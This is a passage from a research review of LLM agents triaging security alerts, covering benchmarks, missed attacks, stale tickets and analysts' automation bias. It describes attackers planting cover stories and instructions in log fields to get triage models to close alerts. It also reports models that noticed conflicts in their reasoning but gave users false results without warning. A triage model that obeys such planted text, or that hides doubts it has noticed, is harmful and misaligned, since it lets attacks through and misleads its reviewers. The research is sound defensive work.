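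Tsegai and colleagues released ALERT-BENCH in October 2026. They built it by replaying four days of recorded company activity through a live SIEM. Their sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a multi-stage attack and 1,022 were benign. An agent reads one alert, searches for related alerts and events, and then either escalates the alert or closes it. The benchmark has no change tickets, account roles or maintenance records, so it can show how agents handle missing evidence but not how they handle a stale ticket.

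All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and they investigated in five ways. Direct-Prompt made up to three searches and answered in a single pass. ReAct read each result before choosing the next search, and Self-Consistency took a majority vote over three ReAct investigations. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification had the agent review its own decision, which on balance made its decisions worse. Direct-Prompt did best, closing 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), and Chain-of-Verification did worst, closing 158.

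Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that fire when a web server answers requests with errors, which happens when an intruder scans a site for hidden pages or weak plugins. No benign alert in the sample came from either rule, so a SOC could have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms by escalating everything from both. The miss rates therefore mainly reflect how GPT-4.1 handled web scanning, and they could be quite different for stolen credentials or data theft. Some analysts would also close an alert about a scan that found nothing, but the benchmark counts that as a miss.

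The agents' search results were closely linked to their verdicts. The table gives the share of attack alerts that three of the approaches closed, in percent:

| Approach | No search returned records | At least one search did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0 | 27.6 |
| ReAct | 98.6 | 30.3 |
| Self-Refine | 96.2 | 37.6 |

Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts when they found no records. Across all five, 211 of the 602 misses followed investigations that found no records. A single empty search among successful ones also made escalation less likely. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9% when two did.

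In this sample, searches found nothing about as often for attacks as for benign alerts. Agents found nothing and closed the alert in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8%) and in 937 of 5,110 investigations of benign ones (18.3%). These counts leave out the minority of cases in which an agent found nothing but escalated anyway. The likelihood ratio was about 1, so an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was benign. Agents were still right most of the time when they closed such alerts, because 82% of all the alerts were benign.

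The benign alerts also serve as a control for whether agents simply escalated any alert for which a search returned records. The closure rate for benign alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether agents found records, so records seem to have helped them recognize attacks without making them suspicious of every alert. The control has limited power, though, because the agents closed nearly all benign alerts anyway. Direct-Prompt's published scores imply that it escalated only one of the 1,022.

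Even with this control, the figures show an association and don't prove that empty results caused the closures. An attack that leaves few traces is harder to search for, and its alert may look more harmless on its own. An agent that already leans toward closing an alert may also write a narrower query.

Two other findings suggest that difficult alerts aren't the whole explanation. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for the same 120 attack alerts and escalated similar numbers of them, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct found no records much more often on the remaining attack alerts, which helps explain why it missed more attacks overall. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five approaches, so at least one approach caught each of the others. To establish the cause, researchers would have to give the same agent each alert twice, once with the records and once without.

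Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, came close to doing this. They gave four small models an invented alert that reported only "suspicious behaviour", along with a summary of event counts, common signatures and busy addresses on a web server. In one version, the model had to decide from the summary. In the other, it could also query the logs and search them for keywords. Each model had 100 runs per version on logs from an attack that included password guessing. The table shows percentages of those runs:

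| Model | Called benign, summary only | Called benign, with queries | Called malicious, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 0 | 94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35 | 3 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 4 | 81 |

No model called the attack malicious from the summary alone, which Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reported as every model failing to identify the attack. But GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always answered "uncertain", which would send the alert to an analyst. Only Gemma consistently closed the alert, and it also called everything benign when there was no attack.

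A model that can answer "uncertain" therefore doesn't have to close an alert wrongly when evidence is missing. ALERT-BENCH allows only two answers, so an uncertain agent has to pick one, and GPT-4.1 usually picked closure. But when "uncertain" was allowed, GPT-5-mini also chose it in all 100 runs on logs from a quiet period, even with queries, so it would have passed every one of those false alarms to an analyst. The experiment used one attack and one quiet period, and repeating them 100 times doesn't show how the models would handle other alerts.

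### Attacks lost with the false alarms

Canale measured how many attacks disappear when a model filters a whole queue of alerts. The single-author study, from November 2026, uses a simulated company modeled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, and the simulation includes 26 types of attack along with legitimate activity that resembles them. Detection software combines weak signals into alerts, which a language model triages using context from identity tables. These tables list each person's role, team, usual working hours and on-call status, and whether each device is in the inventory.

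In the main test, the software raised 114 alerts over a day and a half, 49 of them false alarms. It detected 39 of 73 attacks before any model was involved. Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, then triaged the alerts:

| Result | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms left, out of 49 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed, out of 59 | 31 | 21 |
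| Detected attacks left with no alert, out of 39 | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. An attack can raise several alerts, and analysts can still find it if one remains, so counting whole attacks measures the damage better than counting alerts. ALERT-BENCH counts alerts, and missing one of its 126 alerts about a search for hidden web pages wouldn't necessarily hide the attack.

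With only 39 attacks, the 95% intervals are wide, about 19% to 46% for Gemini 4 and 29% to 59% for flash-lite. The prompt may also have encouraged closures, because it included a warning, with examples, that legitimate activity often looks suspicious. That warning would suit an ordinary SOC, where hardly any alerts come from real attacks, better than this test, where 57% of the scored alerts did. A fixed policy on which alerts the model may close caught some of the attacks the model had missed.

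Stale enrichment can't explain these losses, because the simulation's identity tables were complete and accurate. Canale found that removing the tables lowered flash-lite's recall, the share of all attacks that still had an alert after triage, from 0.30 to 0.21 (from 22 of the 73 attacks to about 15). The number of false alarms didn't change. Many actions look suspicious only to someone who knows the person's job or usual hours, so a model without this context has less reason to escalate them.

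Despite the evidence on over-trust, a SOC that removed all enrichment to protect its model from stale notes could miss more attacks than the notes would have hidden. However, the result comes from one model in one simulated period, and accurate identity tables are probably more useful than a typical collection of old tickets.

The models also caught more attacks when given tools to retrieve events and context themselves, mostly because the tools made them more cautious. Flash-lite's recall rose from 0.30 to 0.47, but its false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Gemini 4's recall rose only from 0.37 to 0.41, and its false alarms rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

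### Cover stories written by attackers

Canale also tested false context that an intruder plants in fields such as command lines and written justifications for emergency access. It first added instructions to the model, such as how to classify the alert, and compared each case with the same case without them.

The instructions had almost no effect. Even when they filled every field the attacker could write to, flash-lite closed one attack because of them and escalated three it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs for other reasons, so differences this small could be noise.

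In a harder test, Canale had another model write text for each attack. This model received only the triage model's verdict and tried again if the alert stayed open. The texts that got alerts closed presented the activity as routine maintenance, an authorized debugging session or work covered by a ticket.

| Result | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any planted text | 19 | 4 |
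| Others closed after one attempt | 22% (6 of 27) | 17% (4 of 24) |
| Others closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Others closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |

The instructions had only one chance, so the fairest comparison is with the cover stories' results after one attempt. Cover stories did better on both models, although the numbers are small. They were still risky for the attacker, since the triage model classified the activity as malicious in more than 80% of all attempts.

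The 56% figure is harder to interpret because each retry could flip the verdict by chance. If every rewording had an independent 10% chance of flipping a verdict, eight attempts would close 57% of the alerts even if the stories had no effect. Chance probably explains less than that, since the 10% includes flips in both directions and a model's responses to similar texts are unlikely to be independent. A comparison with eight harmless rewordings would show how much of the effect came from the stories. Real intruders would also rarely learn whether a SOC had closed an alert, so they would struggle to refine a story this way.

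Like the expired backup ticket, the cover stories offer an innocent reason for events that the logs record but don't explain. The prompt warned the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but that warning applies more naturally to a command than to a plausible explanation. The model also couldn't check any approval a story cited, because it had no ticket system. Park and colleagues found the same weakness for claims that agents could not check.

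Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on synthetic logs. The model never labeled a malicious log benign because of a direct instruction to ignore its prompt. But it did so for 68% of the 120 malicious logs that contained a false claim of authority, such as a note made to look as if it came from the security team. Simple defenses lowered that to between 15% and 33%. Because these notes also included an instruction to label the log benign, we can't tell from this test how well the claim would have worked alone.

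### Why one agent missed only 14 of 475 attacks

An agent built at Amazon Web Services (AWS) performed very differently. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 794 cloud security cases in *SIR-Bench*, and it missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%). They report that tier 2 analysts typically miss 10% to 15%, but that estimate comes from SOC records, not from analysts working on the same cases.

The AWS agent also escalated more false alarms than the other systems:

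| System | Attacks missed | False alarms escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 in the simulated company | 31% | 10% |
| AWS agent | 2.9% | 27% |

Part of the difference is therefore how much evidence each system needed before it escalated. GPT-4.1 escalated only one false alarm but missed 91 attacks. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a false alarm, its errors add up to 911, only slightly better than the 1,022 for escalating every alert. The AWS agent missed 14 attacks and escalated 85 false alarms, which adds up to 225, compared with 319 for escalating everything. Attacks were far more common in both tests than in a real SOC, where an agent that closes most alerts would compare better with escalating everything.

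When evidence was missing, the AWS agent seems to have leaned toward escalating alerts, while GPT-4.1 leaned toward closing them. The AWS agent relied on CloudTrail, which logs actions in a cloud account but doesn't show which programs run inside a machine. This gap matters most in cases involving malicious files, where the agent escalated 52% of false alarms and missed only two of 54 attacks. By comparison, it escalated 17% of false alarms about misconfigured cloud resources.

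A greater willingness to escalate can't explain every result, because some models have made few errors of either kind. In a test reported in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 missed two of 50 attacks and escalated none of 50 false alarms. But as Tsegai and colleagues point out, that benchmark gives the model the captured network traffic along with the alert. It therefore tests how well a model interprets the evidence but not whether it can find it.

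The AWS cases were also built so that an investigation could succeed. The team started with 129 patterns from real incidents and replayed attacks in test accounts, then used a language model to generate variations. Engineers rejected about 15% of the variations because they were unrealistic or left too little evidence. They also designed the false alarms to include clear signs of innocent intent that an investigation would find. A SOC can't reject alerts that have too little evidence, and a misleading ticket may do the most harm in those cases.

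The type of attack probably matters too. Many of the AWS cases involved successful break-ins, changed permissions or stolen data, whereas nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from web scanning. The AWS team also tested its own agent on its own benchmark. Nobody has published results for both agents on the same alerts, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

In another field study, Banstola and colleagues compared their agent's draft verdicts with analysts' final ones on 108 tickets at a university SOC. The agent and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. In five of these cases, the alert matched a signature of malicious traffic but the address had a clean reputation, and the analysts gave the clean reputation more weight than the agent did.

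Nobody independently established which side was right, so the analysts may have trusted the reputation results too much, or the agent may have trusted them too little. The study would also have missed any attack that both the analysts and the agent called benign. In one of the other disagreements, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background, and the agent wrongly reported the sample as having been on the machine. Mistaking which entity the context describes can therefore cause a needless escalation as well as a wrongful closure.

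The agent was uncertain about another 40 tickets, of which analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one signature, which detects a kind of encrypted tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The agent had no source containing this information about students.

*OpenSec* (2026) examines agents that go further and isolate machines or accounts based on misleading evidence. In its exercises, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the exercise before acting. An agent that acts quickly can disrupt legitimate work, so a low rate of wrongly closed alerts isn't enough to show that it weighs evidence well.

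### A test that changes only the enrichment

As of early December 2026, no published triage test appears to keep the logs the same and vary only whether the enrichment is true. Canale's comparison comes closest, but its identity context was either accurate or absent. Eilertsen and colleagues varied access to the logs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, damaged the logs. When they cut off half of the log fields, their system's accuracy at grading risk fell by 5.4 percentage points, to 88.4%. This measures how accurate the system is when the logs are poor, rather than when the enrichment is false.

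*ALIBI* (2026) tests a related problem in malware analysis by planting innocent explanations inside malicious files. It recommends that public benchmarks include samples whose embedded explanations contradict the correct label. It also counts cases in which a verdict drops only from "malicious" to "suspicious", because analysts may then take longer to reach the file. A triage test could also count alerts that stay open but lose priority.

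The backup alert shows how a paired test could work. Researchers would stage the 3 June transfer as a theft and give the model identical logs in four versions of the prompt. Only the ticket would change:

| Version | Ticket in the prompt |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Correct | The migration to this host finished on 12 May, and no further copies have approval |
| Stale | The same ticket before anyone recorded the completion, with a window that closes on 12 May |
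| Wrong entity | A migration to this host with a window that includes 3 June, but for a different backup account |

The model should escalate the alert in every version. Each misleading ticket has a single flaw, unlike the original example, which combines an expired window with a different destination. If the model closed more alerts with the stale ticket than with the wrong-entity one, it would seem to check account names more reliably than dates. The tickets should have the same format and position in the prompt, and similar length, so that these don't affect the comparison.

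The main result would be a flip rate, the share of correct escalations that turn into wrongful closures when the context becomes misleading:

flip rate = alerts escalated with the correct ticket but closed with the misleading one ÷ all alerts escalated with the correct ticket

Suppose researchers run the test on 200 different attack alerts and get these illustrative results:

| | Escalated with stale ticket | Closed with stale ticket |
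|---|---|---|
| Escalated with correct ticket | 120 | 40 |
| Closed with correct ticket | 4 | 36 |

The model escalated 160 alerts when given the correct ticket but closed 40 of those when given the stale one, a flip rate of 25%. The overall share of missed attacks rose from 20% to 38%. The flip rate is a better measure of the ticket's effect because it excludes the 40 attacks that the model closed even with the correct ticket.

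Some verdicts would change even if the ticket stayed the same. Researchers could measure this by running the model twice on the correct version. If 16 of the 160 escalations became closures on the second run, the background rate would be 10%, the same as in Canale's paired runs. The stale ticket would account for about 15 percentage points of the 25% flip rate. With 160 alerts, the flip rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so a test on a few dozen alerts could easily miss an effect of this size.

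If the model closed more alerts with the correct ticket than in the version with no context, the mere mention of a migration might be the cause, even though the ticket states that the work is over. Keeping tickets up to date wouldn't fix this, because the problem would be in how the model interprets tickets in general.

The test also needs benign alerts, because a model that escalated everything would have a flip rate of zero. These alerts could use the same logs, with a valid ticket that covers the account, date and destination. The model should close them, and the share it closes would show whether it resists misleading tickets by checking them or by ignoring all tickets.

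A prompt containing all the evidence would test how the model weighs a ticket against a log. An agent that searches for itself could also fail by reading a reassuring ticket and stopping before it finds the log that contradicts it. Tsegai and colleagues suggest change records and account roles as additional tools for agents like theirs. Researchers could add a ticket search to ALERT-BENCH that returns a correct ticket in one run and a stale one in another, and record which logs the agent reads after each. If the agent read fewer logs after the stale ticket, some of the wrongful closures would come from ending the search too early.

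## Why false verdicts read as well supported, and how reviewers respond

A triage agent usually explains its verdict, and an analyst who checks a closed alert may read only that explanation. Every sentence in the explanation can be accurate even when the alert is part of an attack.

### What a citation check misses

In the constructed backup case, an agent that relied on the ticket might write this:

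> The alert is benign. A change ticket approves a backup migration, and a backup account made the transfer. It copied 40 GB, which is consistent with a migration. A reputation lookup rates the destination as clean. The investigation found no sign of compromise. Confidence is 0.9.

This verdict would pass a citation check, because each statement matches something the agent retrieved. Comparing the verdict with the log shows what it omits:

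| Fact in the log | In the verdict? | How it compares with the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A backup account made the transfer | Yes | Fits |
| The account copied 40 GB | Yes | Fits |
| It signed in from a new address | No | The ticket doesn't explain it |
| The transfer took place on 3 June | No | The approval ended on 12 May |
| The data went to this particular host | Only as "the destination" | The ticket names a different one |

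The agent also left out of its verdict that the reputation result was ninety days old, and it got this wrong without having to invent anything.

Something similar happened in the simulated company. Canale had the models list the events they relied on, and every event they cited was in the evidence. When an alert showed a real attack, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack, yet the same models closed between a third and a half of these alerts. The citation figures combine the alerts the models closed with those they left open, so in the closed ones the models may have cited the attack's events and explained them away, or cited only the harmless events around them.

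Running the model again isn't much of a check either. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite repeated its verdict on all 169 alerts in a second run, including every wrongful closure.

In ContextConflict, Yang and colleagues measured how evenly a model's summary drew on its sources. The score runs from 0, when every document contributes equally, to 100, when one document contributes everything. On opposing opinions, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.5% for faithfulness but 34.5 for unevenness. With only two documents, 34.5 would mean one contributed about 67% and the other 33%. They infer that the bias arises mainly when a model selects evidence.

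The unevenness score is an estimate, although it matched human annotations about as well as the annotators matched each other. Uneven use of evidence can also be right in triage, since a log should outweigh an expired ticket.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

A model may have detected a conflict even if its answer doesn't mention it. Yang and colleagues planted errors in agents' tools and looked at cases in which agents passed on a false result from search or the code executor. Only 4.2% of the final answers in these cases warned the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

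For six models, the researchers also examined the reasoning behind these answers. The table shows how often it mentioned a conflict or the correct value, in percent of the cases where the model adopted a plausible search error or a small arithmetic error:

| Model | Conflict: search | Conflict: code executor | Correct value: search | Correct value: code executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 49.9 | 87.9 | 17.6 | 73.0 |
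| Qwen3-235B | 59.3 | 96.0 | 28.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.4 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 62.8 | 66.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.1 | 60.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 |

The two Qwen models usually had the right number in their reasoning when they gave the user the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of its search cases, but its answers in those cases included no warning. The figures for GPT and Gemini may be too low, because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely adopted arithmetic errors, so its two figures for the code executor are based on few cases.

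An agent could treat the backup ticket the same way. It might notice that the window closed on 12 May, assume the migration had slipped by three weeks, and write only that a ticket approves the work. A reviewer who sees just the final explanation can't question the assumption.

The same researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three open models, recorded just after the code executor returned a result. It separated correct results from altered ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.993 and 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random altered result higher than a random correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

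This doesn't prove that the models disbelieved the altered results. Half of those results had the wrong sign, and multiplying a whole number by a fraction can add decimals, so the classifier may have detected odd-looking numbers rather than disbelief. The similar classifier in ContextConflict has a comparable weakness, since it may have relied partly on prompt length. The written doubts are more direct evidence that a model can detect a problem and still report the false result.

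### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even when a reviewer can read the model's reasoning, that reasoning may not be what led to the verdict. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting into the reasoning a statement that the model would trust the context completely and that no conflict existed. They then had the model give its final answer.

Corrupting the passages reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0% with the five-step decomposition prompt, a relative drop of 64.1%, but only from 63.7% to 61.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For three Claude models using the decomposition prompt, the effect of the same tampering ranged from a 7% drop in accuracy to a 3% gain.

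Gemini's answers therefore depended heavily on the five steps, while the Claude models' answers hardly did. One of those Claude models could give a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. But the Claude models may also have rejected the inserted statement because it was wrong, which would be a strength. The result for Gemini is also ambiguous, because "trust the context completely" is partly an instruction. Chen and colleagues consider 64.1% a likely upper limit on how much the reasoning itself mattered.

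Gemini's small drop with ordinary reasoning may be the more relevant figure for a triage agent that reasons in ordinary prose. It suggests that even a model whose answers can depend on its written steps doesn't always use them.

### Confidence when the context is wrong

Some triage systems also have the model output a confidence score, and close an alert only if the score is above a threshold. This works if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts it scores at 90% are correct.

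In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and the search method. Zero is perfect, and they cite earlier work in which anything above 0.25 counts as unsatisfactory.

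The researchers then controlled which passages two of the models saw. One prompt contained a single correct passage, and another added two passages that supported a wrong answer. The contradictory passages raised the calibration error by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, but the models' average stated confidence barely changed. These percentages are probably absolute increases of about 0.32 and 0.35, because the researchers elsewhere describe a fall of 0.109 in this error as 10.9%.

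That setup resembles the backup alert, where a correct log and a misleading ticket are in the same prompt. Adding two irrelevant passages to the correct one raised the models' average confidence. If triage models behave this way, unrelated asset notes and old tickets could make a verdict look more certain.

Looking things up can also increase confidence in wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: without tools, with tools, and with extra training in using them. The table shows the average confidence on questions that all three versions answered wrongly:

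| Questions | Tool | Without tools | With tools | Trained to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (math) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback a tool gives. Running code produces a definite result that a model can reason from, whereas a web search returns noisy text. Ticket searches and reputation lookups are more like web searches in this respect. But the study tested only one small model and used different questions for each tool, so the subject matter could explain some of the difference.

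Retrieval can leave models underconfident as well as overconfident. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration got worse when none of ten passages supported the right answer. When one helpful passage was included among the others, models tended to be underconfident, except on questions they knew nothing about.

In one of Canale's tests, flash-lite could close a security alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below a set limit. The published counts imply that it closed 38 false alarms and 17 alerts that showed an attack. About 69% of these closures were therefore correct, with a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with a stated confidence of at least 90% for each.

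More than half of the alerts in that test came from attacks. In an ordinary queue, where attacks are rare, most closures would be right even if the model were no better at recognizing attacks. Good calibration across a whole queue could therefore hide poor calibration on the alerts that matter most.

A model's stated confidence can also be meaningless. Canale trained small models for triage on example answers that all gave a confidence of 0.9. Every trained model then output 0.9 on every alert, so a confidence threshold couldn't separate sound closures from doubtful ones.

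### How analysts respond to a wrong verdict

People who review automated decisions are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how this affects security triage. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial evaluated a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. It randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups:

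| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown |
| Blind | 59 | Same as for the Aware group | Hidden |

Each analyst judged 25 emails using screenshots, message text and lists of links. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. The agent had classified every email in the pool correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To make a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a real phishing email and attached the agent's explanation for a similar harmless one. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the agent's explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono also made sure no detail in the explanation obviously conflicted with the email.

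This is close to a wrongful closure with a persuasive explanation. Every queue contained one such email, along with one harmless email that the agent had supposedly called malicious. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Email | What the analysts did | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, wrongly called harmless | Missed it | 46 | 17 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Flagged it | 54 | 48 |
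| Attack, correctly called malicious | Caught it | 88 | 82 |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | Cleared it | 86 | 65 |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict were 2.7 times as likely to miss the attack as analysts who saw no verdict. Each analyst judged one such email, so roughly 26 of 56 missed the attack with the false verdict, compared with 9 of 52 without a verdict. The difference in clearing harmless emails was also statistically significant, but the other two differences were not.

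The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. The Aware group saw all the emails labeled malicious first, so they may have expected the rest to be safe. A comparison with the Blind group would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono uses that group only to break down the productivity gains.

Deferring to the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Bono told the Aware group that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and in their queue 19 of 20 were. For every 20 such verdicts, the Aware group flagged about four fewer harmless emails than the Control group would have, but missed 0.29 more attacks. By that count, seeing the verdicts helped overall unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless escalation.

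Bono concludes that the analysts did not simply accept "malicious" verdicts, because they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group did and were not significantly more likely to flag a harmless email. But with about 50 judgments in each group, the trial could have missed an effect of well over ten percentage points. Analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied overturned seven of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and none of its "benign" ones, which gives Bono's conclusion some support.

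The explanations may contribute to this difference. In one "malicious" verdict, the agent points to a fake DocuSign notification and a link to an unrelated domain, both of which an analyst can check. In one example of the opposite verdict, it reports "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". It notes that the sender is new and the domain has no known reputation, but dismisses both points. An analyst who doubts that verdict has to work out what the agent might have overlooked.

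Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this practice because analysts would mostly agree with the agent. But the Aware group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared, or about one for every 37 "not malicious" emails they read. Microsoft's internal measurements suggest that the agent misses about one malicious email in five, so this review could catch a meaningful number of attacks. Again, whether it is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

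### Experience, effort and what practitioners report

The evidence is mixed on whether experienced analysts resist bad advice better than less experienced ones. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies in which a system recommends one option and a person decides, and found conflicting results on whether subject experts show automation bias.

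In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience caught more of the malicious emails than analysts with more experience, by 8 to 9 percentage points. Bono attributes this to junior analysts handling more reported phishing in their daily work. Recent practice at the task may therefore matter more than seniority, although this result is about spotting phishing in general, not resisting a wrong verdict.

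Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. In triage, overturning a closure takes extra work because the analyst has to open the ticket and compare its dates and destination with the log, while accepting it requires nothing further.

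Reviewers may also lose some of their skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. A SOC that relies on analysts to catch an agent's mistakes could face the same problem if those analysts rarely investigate alerts without the agent.

Survey answers suggest that practitioners know AI can mislead them. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* reports on the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Of these, 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives and confident but wrong answers. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times.

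The survey's answers are opinions and recollections, not measured error rates, and its questions covered more than alert triage. Respondents could report only the mistakes they had discovered, so the survey probably misses many wrongful closures.

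## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce over-trust by changing the prompt and data a model reads, changing the model itself, reviewing its verdict, and using software to limit what it may decide. Prompts, labels and training have brought small or uneven gains. Some changes to how an agent investigates and which alerts it may close have helped much more, although none of these trials gave the model an expired change ticket.

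### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues, who planted errors in agents' tools, added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models:

- Compare: before answering, check the tool's central claim against prior knowledge and the constraints of the task.
- Verify: if a result conflicts with that knowledge, make one clearly different follow-up query to look for independent evidence against it.
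- Disclose: if the evidence is inconsistent, give the user the competing claims and the basis for each.

The table shows how each instruction changed the adoption of plausible errors and the accuracy with correct results, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
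| Compare | −5.3 | −3.3 | −9.8 | −4.5 | −9.0 | +0.2 |
| Verify | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −9.8 | +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Verify offers the best tradeoff, because it lowered adoption of errors with all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. Even with Verify, the agents adopted 70.0% of the plausible search errors. Compare reduced accuracy more, mainly because of one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. If adopting an error and losing a correct answer were equally harmful, Compare would help in search on balance only when more than about 38% of the results were false. If adopting an error were ten times as harmful, the threshold would be about 6%.

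The instructions helped most where the models could check claims against prior knowledge. With Verify, the adoption rate for false claims about novels fell from 33.0% to 23.5%, but the rate for papers published after the models' training stayed at 58%. Models likewise lack prior knowledge of company tickets, so a triage prompt would have to direct the model to check the logs instead. The trial may also understate the benefit of verification, because follow-up queries went to the same altered tool, whereas a triage agent can often query a second log store.

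Kaynar and colleagues tried an honesty prompt, which told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs with a tool fault, and correct answers fell by less than a percentage point. With truncated data, however, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because the instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing. Having agents write out their reasoning reduced fabrication more. Without it, overall fabrication rose to 25.6%, and fabrication with truncated data rose to 52%.

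### Labels for reliability, age and scope

Whoever supplies the data can also attach a warning to it. Yang and colleagues labeled the altered search results with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating, and told the agents to consider the label. A "Low" rating reduced adoption by 4.0 points compared with no label, and "High" made no clear difference. Numerical ratings had a smaller effect: adoption was only 2.3 points lower at 0.10 than at 0.95, which could be due to chance given how many comparisons they made. When they left out the instruction, none of the labels had a clear effect.

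These are weak responses to a warning that a source is usually wrong, consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that small models barely adjust to a source's stated accuracy. The agents also had no better-rated result to choose, because all the results in a run carried the same label. The researchers labeled only false results, so the trial didn't measure how often a "Low" rating would lead an agent to reject a correct result.

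A general rating also gives an agent little to work with. A ticket system might be 90% reliable overall, but that figure can't distinguish the tickets that cover a transfer from those that don't. Fields for age, scope and source could. In the backup example, they might look like this:

| Item | Age | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change ticket | Approval ended 22 days before the transfer | Names a different destination | Company ticket system |
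| Reputation lookup | 90 days old | Covers this host, not this transfer | Outside feed |

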